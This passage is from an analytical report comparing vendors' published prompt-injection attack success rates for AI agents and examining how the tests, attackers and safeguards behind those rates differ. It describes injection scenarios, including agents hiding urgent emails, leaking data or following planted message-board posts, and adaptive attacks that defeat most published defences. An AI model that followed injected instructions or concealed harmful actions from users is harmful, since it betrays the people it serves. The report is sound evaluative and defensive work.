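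The September results are now one release behind, because Anthropic announced a newer model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blogger's review of the card. That section is the place for Fable 5.2 users to look, because the Fable 5.1 rates may not apply to them.

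### OpenAI's defender success rates

OpenAI also publishes a short safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no percentage. OpenAI refers readers to the full system card, where it reports that the defender success rate on indirect injections rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra.

The attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Expressed as defender success, the same change is a rise of less than four percentage points. The two forms contain the same information, but readers may react to them differently.

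The press had already reported Sol's results as attack success rates. OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August 2026, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol. The rate was slightly lower for two other versions of GPT-5.6, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against Sol.

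Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI calls this test saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly distinguish between good models. It had already dropped two older injection tests for the same reason. Astra's score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it resists harder attacks.

All of these attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for finding prompts that made other models break their instructions. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injection. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it complicates the test, because a model may do well partly by having learned to resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. OpenAI guarded against this in one of its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It mentions no such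 precaution for the injection test.

The 99.79% is also harder to interpret than Anthropic's figures. OpenAI averages it "per defender query", which suggests an attempt-level rate, but it does not give the number of attacks or say whether the product's safeguards were on. It does say they were on for the IPI benchmark, which it reports separately. The remaining 0.21% may therefore be a result for the model alone and not a residual rate.

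Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat compared the two companies' cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 broke down attack success rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave injection scores but not by surface. OpenAI has since published more, including separate results for direct and indirect attacks. But its 99.79% figure for indirect attacks is still a single average, so a user cannot tell from it how Astra does in a browser.

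#### Results under other headings

Some of the most relevant results in OpenAI's card are outside the prompt injection section. OpenAI files one such test under alignment. In it, an agent had to do a browsing task and could also reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. These posts are instructions planted in third-party content, so the test is very close to an indirect injection test.

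GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. An appendix gives 11% for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the new family. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary website. A customer choosing between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol would still want to know about the difference, but might miss it by reading only the section on prompt injection.

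The card also has figures for harm without an attacker. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data. Astra caused such an outcome in 3.0% of cases when it had the default rules on when to ask for confirmation. That is about 14 times the 0.21% for injections. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult too, so neither figure is the rate to expect in ordinary use. But a user who checked only the injection result would miss a risk that may be at least as large.

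#### The dots appendix

Dots work continuously and read new emails as they arrive, which gives attackers many chances. OpenAI put the test results for dots in the GPT-6 Astra card, so a user would have to know which model powers dots to find the results. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and added the dots appendix on 29 September, so anyone who read the card at launch would not have seen the appendix.

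In the bulk test, each run delivered 500 simulated emails to a dot, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. OpenAI recorded no successful attacks in 100 valid runs, which included 16,600 attack emails in total. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on the dot's actions. None of its 2,638 valid attempts, made in 100 separate chains, succeeded. GPT-Red had details of the dots' confirmation rules and available tools, which is more information than most real attackers would have.

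These results are strong, but the 16,600 emails are not independent tests, because GPT-Red wrote all of them and each of the 100 runs received 166. If each run counts as one test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of runs in which an attack succeeds.

Human testers had more success than GPT-Red. They impersonated colleagues and posed as online services, and their early work led OpenAI to change the confirmation rules. OpenAI acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. It launched dots anyway because the attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. OpenAI gives no success rate for these human attacks, so a reader who saw only the zeros in the appendix would not know that the testers had found anything.

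OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether the company has published injection results for that model, and the 99.79% figure may not apply to it.

### Jailbreak scores

OpenAI's jailbreak scores are in the same card, a few paragraphs before the injection results, and they also measure how often the defense succeeds. OpenAI measured them without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production. It expects the complete product to be much harder to jailbreak.

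One test replays a fixed list of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reports the share that the model refuses. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would work on its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. This explains some of Astra's lead over them, and a list written to defeat Astra would probably narrow that lead.

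In another test, the attacker converses with the model and adjusts its approach based on the answers. OpenAI plots the model's score against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. The model passes at n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so the score is one minus the attack success rate at n attempts.

A model that resists 99 attempts and complies on the hundredth would pass at a budget of 99 attempts and fail at a budget of 100. Reporting results at different budgets is more informative than a single refusal rate because it shows how quickly the defence weakens under repeated attempts. Anthropic's scenario-level rates for prompt injection work the same way, except that they give the attacker's success rate instead of the defender's.

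The easiest jailbreak score to find is Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in cyber jailbreak tests, which OpenAI published in a blog post two days before the system card. The post discussed whether OpenAI could safely release a model that finds and exploits unknown security flaws. A customer who mistook the score for a measure of inbox safety might expect 8.5% of malicious emails to get through, but the figure for indirect injections was 0.21%.

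### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and xAI

Google's figure in the table at the start of this section comes from a competitor. Anthropic published the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in its system card, in a chart of results on the IPI benchmark. Gray Swan ran the tests, which is some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose to publish the chart in a document about its own model. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public versions, which may or may not have had extra safeguards, so a Google customer could not tell whether the 9.2% was a residual rate. That customer would also have little reason to look for the figure in a document about Claude.

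According to press coverage in spring 2026, Google and Meta published no comparable figure for a browser agent. The Gemini result neither refutes nor confirms this, because the figure comes from Anthropic's card and the benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, with no separate browser category. The claim should not be repeated as a description of late 2026 until someone has checked Google's and Meta's current documents for products such as Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse agent.

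PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several of Microsoft's defences, including strengthened system prompts, spotlighting (which separates untrusted content from the rest of the input), and a detection product called Prompt Shields. It also reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser extension succeeded 1% of the time in a test. Because it gives no such rate for Microsoft, a buyer can't use the article to decide which company's agent is safer. Microsoft may well publish a rate elsewhere.

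Even this much is unsettled for Perplexity and xAI. A prospective buyer of an agent from any of the five companies would do best to ask the company directly for the attack success rate, the surface, the safeguards that were on and the number of attempts. Anthropic's system cards show that a vendor can supply all of these.

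## Whether rates can be compared across vendors

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them published at least six attack success rates for prompt injection against it, from about 0.05% to 27.0%:

| Rate | Published by | Attacks | Set-up | What counts as one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.05% | OpenAI | Direct, from GPT-Red | Safeguards not stated | Each attempt |
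| 3.77% | OpenAI | Indirect, from GPT-Red | Safeguards not stated | Each attempt |
| 5.83% | Anthropic | Indirect, tuned on an older Claude model | Codex in Auto-review mode | Each attempt |
| 19.03% | Anthropic | The same as for 5.83% | Codex in Full Access mode | Each attempt |
| 20.0% | Anthropic | IPI benchmark, 1,130 attacks | Public version of the model | Any success in 15 attempts |
| 27.0% | OpenAI | IPI benchmark, 1,810 attacks | Safeguards not stated | Any success in 15 attempts |

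All six may be correct. They differ because the testers measured different things.

### Six rates for one model

The two lowest rates involve the same attacker, GPT-Red, and are calculated the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the model. The attacker controls a single message, which comes from the user in the direct test and through a tool in the indirect test. Sol was about 75 times as likely to fail the indirect test, so anyone who took the direct rate of 0.05% as the risk from a malicious web page would greatly underestimate that risk.

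The 3.77% and 5.83% rates come from tests that differed in almost every way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the 5.83% rate, which comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired. Trajectory Labs used different scenarios and attacks, and it ran Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in Auto-review mode. In that mode, a second model checks certain commands and blocks those it judges unsafe, which should have lowered the 5.83% rate. But OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, which should have lowered the 3.77% rate. Readers cannot tell from the two rates alone how much each difference mattered.

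The choice of attacker alone can greatly change the measured success rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios copied from a public competition, using the same older model, GPT-5.1, as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

The increase from 5.83% to 19.03% is the easiest to interpret because only the permission mode changed. These rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes, each out of 720 attempts, so auto-review seems to have stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

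Trajectory Labs' 19.03% is a success rate per attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the 20.0%, which is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic also reported a single-attempt rate of 3.1% for Sol on the same benchmark. Per attempt, the Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded about six times as often as the benchmark's.

The 20.0% and 27.0% rates come from two editions of the IPI benchmark. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI added attacks from a round in April. The model may also have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an update on 6 August, distinguishes the new version of Sol in ChatGPT from the July version, which stayed in Codex. OpenAI notes in its September card that results for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

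These details affect what a buyer might conclude. In July Anthropic reported 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on the smaller set of attacks, and in September OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the larger one. Sol was tested on both sets, so its rates allow a rough comparison. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's on the larger set, which suggests that Opus 5 is more robust. But this assumes that the added attacks raised every model's rate in the same proportion.

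That assumption is shaky, because the tests do not even agree on the order of OpenAI's own models. These are attack success rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6, with OpenAI's older search test converted from a defender score:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks from GPT-Red | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
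| IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

A different model ranks first on each test. Some of the small gaps may be noise, but Luna had the lowest rate against GPT-Red and more than twice Sol's rate on the IPI benchmark. The order of Anthropic's models also changes. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 without safeguards in Anthropic's July coding and browser tests, but on the IPI benchmark its rate was 5.9% at 15 attempts, nearly three times that of Opus 5. If tests can reverse the order of models from one company, a small difference between companies on a single test is weak evidence that one company's model is more resistant.

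### The competition behind the IPI benchmark

The IPI benchmark is the closest thing the industry has to a shared test of prompt injection. It grew out of a public competition that Gray Swan hosted, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

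The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In one of them, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and an attacker who controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox tries to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote an attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the site gave the models random names.

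Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gave feedback on the scoring and scenarios. A test that several rivals helped shape deserves more trust than a vendor's own test. But the paper lists no authors from Google or xAI, whose models participants also attacked. Gray Swan gave its partners the successful attacks on their own models, so a partner could have used them to prepare for later rounds.

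Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 0.5%. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Scores on a benchmark of hard science questions, a test of general capability, did not predict these results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but Gemini's attack success rate was nearly twice as high.

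The definition of success affects the size of these gaps. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also kept it from the user in its final reply. By this measure, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5. But Gemini took the harmful action, whether or not it told the user, in about 16% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in roughly 2%, a ratio of about eight to one. The smaller ratio is more relevant when the damage is irreversible, since a user who learns that an agent has sent a file to a stranger cannot get the file back.

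#### How the choice of attacks changes the result

Gray Swan turned the competition into a benchmark by collecting 2,679 successful attacks and running them again on all the models. Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest in the competition, was at 45%, below Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL at 53%.

The results of such a replay depend heavily on which models the attacks were first found on. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, but none of those from Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. The collection contained 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 found on Opus 4.5. With more attacks from Opus 4.5, the rates for most models would have been higher.

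The benchmark in Anthropic's July card uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they had transferred well between models. Selecting attacks this way makes the test less dependent on the quirks of any one model. It also leaves out attacks that work on only one model, so a model with an unusual weakness could look safer than it is.

A model is at a further disadvantage if participants attacked it while the organisers were collecting the attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that this applies to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and says Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others. The earlier competition suggests how large the effect can be. When Gray Swan reran the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, at least half worked on it again. Those attacks made up less than 2% of the collection but about a third of all successes against Opus 4.5.

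Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the public versions of rival models may have had some. This difference probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, because any hidden safeguards would have helped the rivals.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments. They asked vendors to switch off any filters, disabled thinking for most models and judged each attack only once per model. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

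They also describe the rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants knew more about the target than a real attacker would. This is doubtful because the bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, and GPT-Red broke more than six times as many scenarios as humans did in OpenAI's copy of the competition.

### The test that Anthropic commissioned

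Trajectory Labs tested how often an injected instruction could make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but with only 72 scenarios, the true scenario-level rate could still be about 4%.

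The comparison with Sol was fair in several respects. Every model faced the same scenarios and attacks, and Trajectory Labs wrote one browser integration for both companies' agents. Claude Code and Codex each ran with its own automatic reviewer. Sol used its highest reasoning setting, "max", while the Claude models used "high", though more reasoning does not reliably make a model safer against injection.

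Anthropic adds that the attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison, so all the models compared faced unfamiliar attacks. But the choice of Opus 4.7 may have favoured Claude, because Anthropic had good reason to fix that model's weaknesses in later models and OpenAI did not. Attacks tuned on one Claude model also may not work best on other Claude models. In Gray Swan's competition, the attacks that beat the strongest Claude model worked well on other vendors' models too.

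The shared integration used in the test also bypassed safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions, so the test left out protections that many customers would have. Anthropic says the results should be viewed as measuring the underlying model. The omission matters most for OpenAI, whose models had higher attack success rates in browser tasks, where the missing safeguards might have helped.

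The larger worry is that Anthropic paid for the test, chose the rival and decided whether to publish. It released the results in a post promoting auto mode, and it might not have released them if Sol had won. The comparison may also be out of date, because Trajectory Labs tested the version of Codex available on 17 July and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic's post. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote and acknowledged that it could change the results.

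These choices may have widened the gap, but they probably did not create it. With the automatic reviewers off, attacks succeeded against Sol 19.03% of the time and against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time, a ratio of about 200 to one. On the IPI benchmark, the ratio between Sol and Opus 5 was about 15 to one for a single attempt and ten to one for 15 attempts. OpenAI's own card, which used a larger set of attacks, reported a higher rate for Sol than Anthropic did. A buyer in August 2026 could reasonably have concluded that the latest Claude models resisted indirect injection better than Sol, but not that they were 200 times safer.

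### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates estimate must be worth comparing. As an example, they note that medical researchers would not compare the share of patients alive two years after one treatment with the share alive three years after another. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate must be a good estimate of its quantity.

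To define an attack success rate, testers have to specify what counts as a success, which population of attack goals they sample from, what the attacker knows and can do, and how they combine repeated attempts. The rates for Sol in Codex's two permission modes match on all of these, so the difference between them is informative. The 19.03% and 20.0% rates are not comparable, because one describes single attempts and the other describes 15 attempts. A larger sample would make each rate more precise but would not make them comparable.

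Even when two rates measure the same quantity, a poor grader can change which model looks safer to a buyer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study that scored two Claude models with two graders. A rule-based grader gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running the same test on every product is not enough to make their rates comparable, for example when a benchmark has leaked into one system's training data. Similarly, if OpenAI ran GPT-Red against both Claude and Sol, the results would favour OpenAI, because only Sol would have trained against that attacker.

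They also argue that an identical procedure isn't always necessary. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but it can apply one definition of toxicity to both. Similarly, a browser agent and a coding agent might need different scenarios with a common definition of harm. The testers would have to show that the scenarios are equally hard. Gray Swan's competition recorded success rates of 4.82% for tool use and 2.51% for coding, but the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that their coding material, which came from real transcripts, resembled what the models had seen in safety training.

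If buyers applied these conditions strictly, they could hardly compare any two vendors today. That is too cautious when several imperfect tests show a wide gap in the same direction, as they did for Claude and Sol. When the gap is small, such as 5.5% against 5.9%, the conditions give buyers a good reason to ignore it when choosing a vendor.

### What drug labels and phone locks do about it

US prescription drug labels list how often side effects occurred in clinical trials. They routinely carry a standard warning that, because trial conditions vary widely, these rates cannot be directly compared with another drug's and may not reflect the rates seen in practice. To claim on a label that its drug causes fewer side effects than a competing one, a manufacturer generally needs adequate and well-controlled studies that support the comparison.

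AI companies have adopted a small part of this practice. Beside its results on disallowed content, OpenAI warns that scores from its previous system cards should generally not be compared directly with the latest ones, because graders, datasets and other details change. These reasons apply even more strongly to a competitor's scores, since another company is likely to differ in all of these details. Vendors could easily add a similar warning beside every attack success rate they publish.

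The Trajectory Labs test is closer to the kind of study a drug company would need, because it ran the same attacks on both companies' products. Drug companies also pay for comparisons with their rivals, but US law requires sponsors to register most such trials publicly around the time they start, which makes an unfavourable result harder to hide. A vendor that commissions a comparison of AI agents could similarly publish the test plan, the product versions and the names of the rivals before testing begins, which would make a favourable result much easier to trust.

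Drug trials are a poor guide to how long a comparison of two agents stays valid. Attackers look for new techniques once the old ones stop working, so the comparison can go out of date much faster than one between two drugs, whose side effects do not adapt.

Android sorts face and fingerprint sensors into classes. Testers try to fool each sensor with fakes, such as photographs or moulded fingerprints, and the share it accepts is its spoof acceptance rate. This rate can be at most 7% for the strongest class and 20% for the middle class. Sensors in the strongest class can unlock the cryptographic keys that protect data in apps, while those in the weakest can unlock the phone but cannot approve anything inside an app.

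Classes of this kind would suit AI agents in some ways. Readers would be less likely to read meaning into the difference between 2.0% and 2.6%, and the result would be tied to a decision that users face. For example, users might let an agent in the weakest class read public web pages but not open a mailbox.

Android can only do this because Google prescribes how to test the sensors. Without a common test for prompt injection, a vendor could choose its class by choosing the test. Under Android's limits, Sol's results on different tests would put it in the strongest class (0.05%, 3.77% and 5.83%), the middle class (19.03% and 20.0%) and the weakest class (27.0%).

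### Candidates for a common test

Gray Swan's benchmark has a head start as a common measure because Anthropic and OpenAI both already report it. Gray Swan intends to update it every quarter with new attacks and scenarios. But Gray Swan also supplies companies it would be judging. Anthropic, for instance, uses its Shade attacker. Vendors also currently decide which results to put in their system cards. Anthropic's chart and OpenAI's come from different editions of the benchmark, and readers have to check the captions to see this.

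CAISI has no agent to sell. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. CAISI has also compared vendors by name. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it found them easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving up users' login credentials. Some buyers outside the United States may hesitate to rely on a US agency to compare US and Chinese products. CAISI writes that it will use the competition data to improve its own measurements and advise on future competitions, but it does not mention a regular ranking or a certificate.

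A common test would need access to the complete product, which the UK AI Security Institute has had before. In 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. According to OpenAI, the work covered everything from single responses to the product as a customer would use it. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The two teams were in contact about once a week.

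This is a good way to improve a product, but it makes products hard to compare. A vendor that has had ten rounds of help will look better than one that has had two, and the institute would partly be grading its own advice. The institute could avoid this by having one team help the vendor and another test the finished product with attacks the vendor had never seen.

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its computing speed benchmarks, has the most experience with publishing grades. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in late 2024, rates chat systems on a five-step scale from poor to excellent based on their answers to hazardous prompts. MLCommons keeps some of these prompts secret. The scale and secret prompts would be useful in a test of agents, but AILuminate is designed to assess what a chat system writes, so its grades don't measure whether a malicious email can hijack an agent.

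Whoever runs a common test, its results can be compared over time only if the test stays fixed. But CAISI argues that security evaluations must keep evolving because real attackers do. Every vendor would eventually learn to pass a fixed set of attacks. If the attacks changed each quarter, though, nobody could tell whether a lower rate meant a safer product or an easier test.

One way to make rates comparable is to fix the set of attacks for each round, run them on every vendor's default product in the same week, and include the same unchanged older model in every round as a reference. If OpenAI had kept one version of Sol available for this purpose, the rise from 20.0% to 27.0% would have shown how much stronger the attacks had become.

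## How published rates hold up after launch

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with a new set of safeguards. Nine months later, it ran a newer test on Opus 4.5 with the safeguards from November 2025, and 16.7% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose because Anthropic had found better attacks, not because the product had become weaker.

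A published rate goes out of date as attacks improve, as vendors change the model and safeguards behind a product's name, and as they retire tests that their models have learned to pass.

### Claude in Chrome after the pilot

These are the main results that Anthropic has published for its browser agent:

| Published | What Anthropic tested | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot, with safeguards | 123 test cases | 11.2% |
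| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, new safeguards | Automated attacker using known techniques | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, no added safeguards | Original test, now retired | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, safeguards from November 2025 | Newer test, attacks from professional red-teamers | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, full safeguards | Newer test | 0% to 0.3% |

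Anthropic helped readers by running the old configuration on the new test. Without that result, the published rates would have fallen smoothly from 11.2% to 1.4% to almost zero, and outsiders could not have known how much the November figure depended on the choice of attacks.

Extended thinking may also explain some of the increase from 1.4% to 16.7%. Anthropic ran the November test without it and the August test with it, and it had sharply raised the rate against Opus 4.8 in the July browser test. The change of grader probably doesn't explain the increase, because the stricter grading should have lowered the rate.

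The effect of the safeguards can be isolated by comparing results with and without them on the same test. Anthropic has introduced two sets of safeguards and later tested each against a new set of attacks:

| Safeguards | Effect in the test published with them | Effect in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23.6% to 11.2% | 13.8% to 10.7% (Sonnet 4), 8.0% to 7.6% (Opus 4.5) |
| November 2025 | 8.0% to 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | 17.6% to 16.7% (Opus 4.5) |

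Both sets of safeguards did much worse the second time. The November safeguards at first stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but later stopped only about 5%.

This probably reflects how Anthropic builds its defences. When an attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to a library used to train later models and safeguards, so the defences tend to be strongest against attacks similar to those in the library. The full safeguards of August 2026 also include a classifier that checks Claude's actions. It may hold up better because it does not need to recognise the attack, but nobody will know until Anthropic tests the safeguards against the next set of attacks.

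### What the 1% told a buyer

The November result was useful to a buyer because it showed that techniques already known to work now rarely succeeded, that the new safeguards were much better than the pilot's, and that Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the four models tested. Anthropic also warned that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

A buyer could not learn from the published rate how the agent would do against techniques that Anthropic had not yet collected. The weakness behind the 16.7% was presumably there in November 2025, though real attackers may not have known how to exploit it. A careful reader could have suspected this from the November chart, where the pilot's safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5 even though they were only three months old.

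The 1.4% rate also did not show how many environments attackers could break. They had 100 attempts in each one, and Anthropic divided the total successes by all the attacks the model encountered. Each result was based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% represents about 30 to 45 successes. Those could all have come from one environment or been spread across nearly every environment in the test.

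Many users were not running Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the extension had used Haiku 4.5 by default since 15 October 2025. Haiku's rate with the new safeguards was 2.4%, the highest of the four. In early 2026, Anthropic's help pages gave the rate as "approximately 1%" and mentioned only Opus 4.5, according to a copy that the GitHub user thedavidyoungblood preserved in *Getting Started with Claude in Chrome*. A subscriber who had never changed the model would have read a figure less than half the rate for the model she was probably using.

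### Other defences under adaptive attack

Anthropic's experience is typical. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The developers had mainly tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks, or against general attack programs that weren't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In one method, a language model generates variations on an attack, a program scores how well each one works, and the best are used to start the next round.

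Two of the defences, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Prompt sandwiching does this by repeating the request after the untrusted content. On a public benchmark of agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

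Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In a subset of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a determined attacker could break each defence at all, so their results do not mean that a typical product fails nine times in ten. Most of the 12 defences were single techniques, and the team tested each one separately. The attacker had plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, could see the confidence score after every try. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

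Products and some of the tests have improved since October 2025. Anthropic now cites the 2025 study in its system cards as a reason to use adaptive attackers. In Anthropic's July 2026 coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in only four against Opus 5 with probes on. Few of the defences in the 2025 study held up nearly as well.

But even an adaptive test's result depends on the attacker's strength as well as the product's. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that the existing version of the Shade attacker could not find any successful coding attacks against its latest models. A vendor that tested only with that version could have published a rate of zero in good faith. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger version on older models. The new version broke Opus 4.8 in 95% of scenarios without thinking or safeguards, and in 37.5% with both.

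### Why vendors retire tests

Anthropic retired its original browser test in August 2026 because the test was saturated. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the same reason for dropping other injection tests, including Gray Swan's older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART).

A developer may retire a test while some attacks still work. When Anthropic described ART as largely saturated in May, an attacker with 100 attempts still had a 9.6% chance of success against Opus 4.8 with thinking and 14.4% without. Anthropic still had good reasons to replace the test. Gray Swan had collected the attacks against earlier models, the test covered only tool use, and the results were noisy because there were so few successes in 19 scenarios.

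Replacing a test also means the new rates can't be compared with earlier ones, because harder attacks can raise the published rate even when the product has improved. Anthropic warned readers in May not to compare its new coding results with those in earlier cards. A buyer who missed the warning could have mistaken the effect of a stronger attacker for a decline in the product.

A vendor could exploit this by advertising a zero attack success rate on an old test while quietly working on a new one. Running an old model on both tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5, makes this harder to hide.

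### One product name, several products

The name "Claude in Chrome" has covered several products. The extension's default model changed to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and to Haiku 4.5 in October. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a larger change in 2026, when the side panel began to run the same kind of session as the company's desktop agent. By then, Anthropic had also added the check on Claude's actions. A user can learn very little about this product from the pilot's 11.2% rate, and not much more from the 1.4% rate.

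Updates usually make a product harder to attack, but not always. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 six weeks later. With thinking and safeguards on, the share of single attack attempts that succeeded rose from 0.43% to 2.09% in the coding test and from 0.61% to 5.11% in the computer-use test. Anthropic acknowledged the slight regression in coding but believed Opus 4.8 struck a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

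That may well have been the right decision for most customers, who lose time to every false alarm and may never be attacked. But if a company had approved computer use based on the Opus 4.7 results and then switched models, its figure would have been about eight times too low, and it would have had to read the new system card to find out.

### A zero in the test and an attack that works

A published rate can also lose much of its value within weeks, even if the product doesn't change. In early August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, and published the commissioned test in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. Willison wrote at the time that he wanted more independent confirmation.

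On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80%, from samples of about five runs each.

With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even 15% is far higher than any rate compatible with the 720 failures for the attacks in the commissioned test, so chance does not explain the gap.

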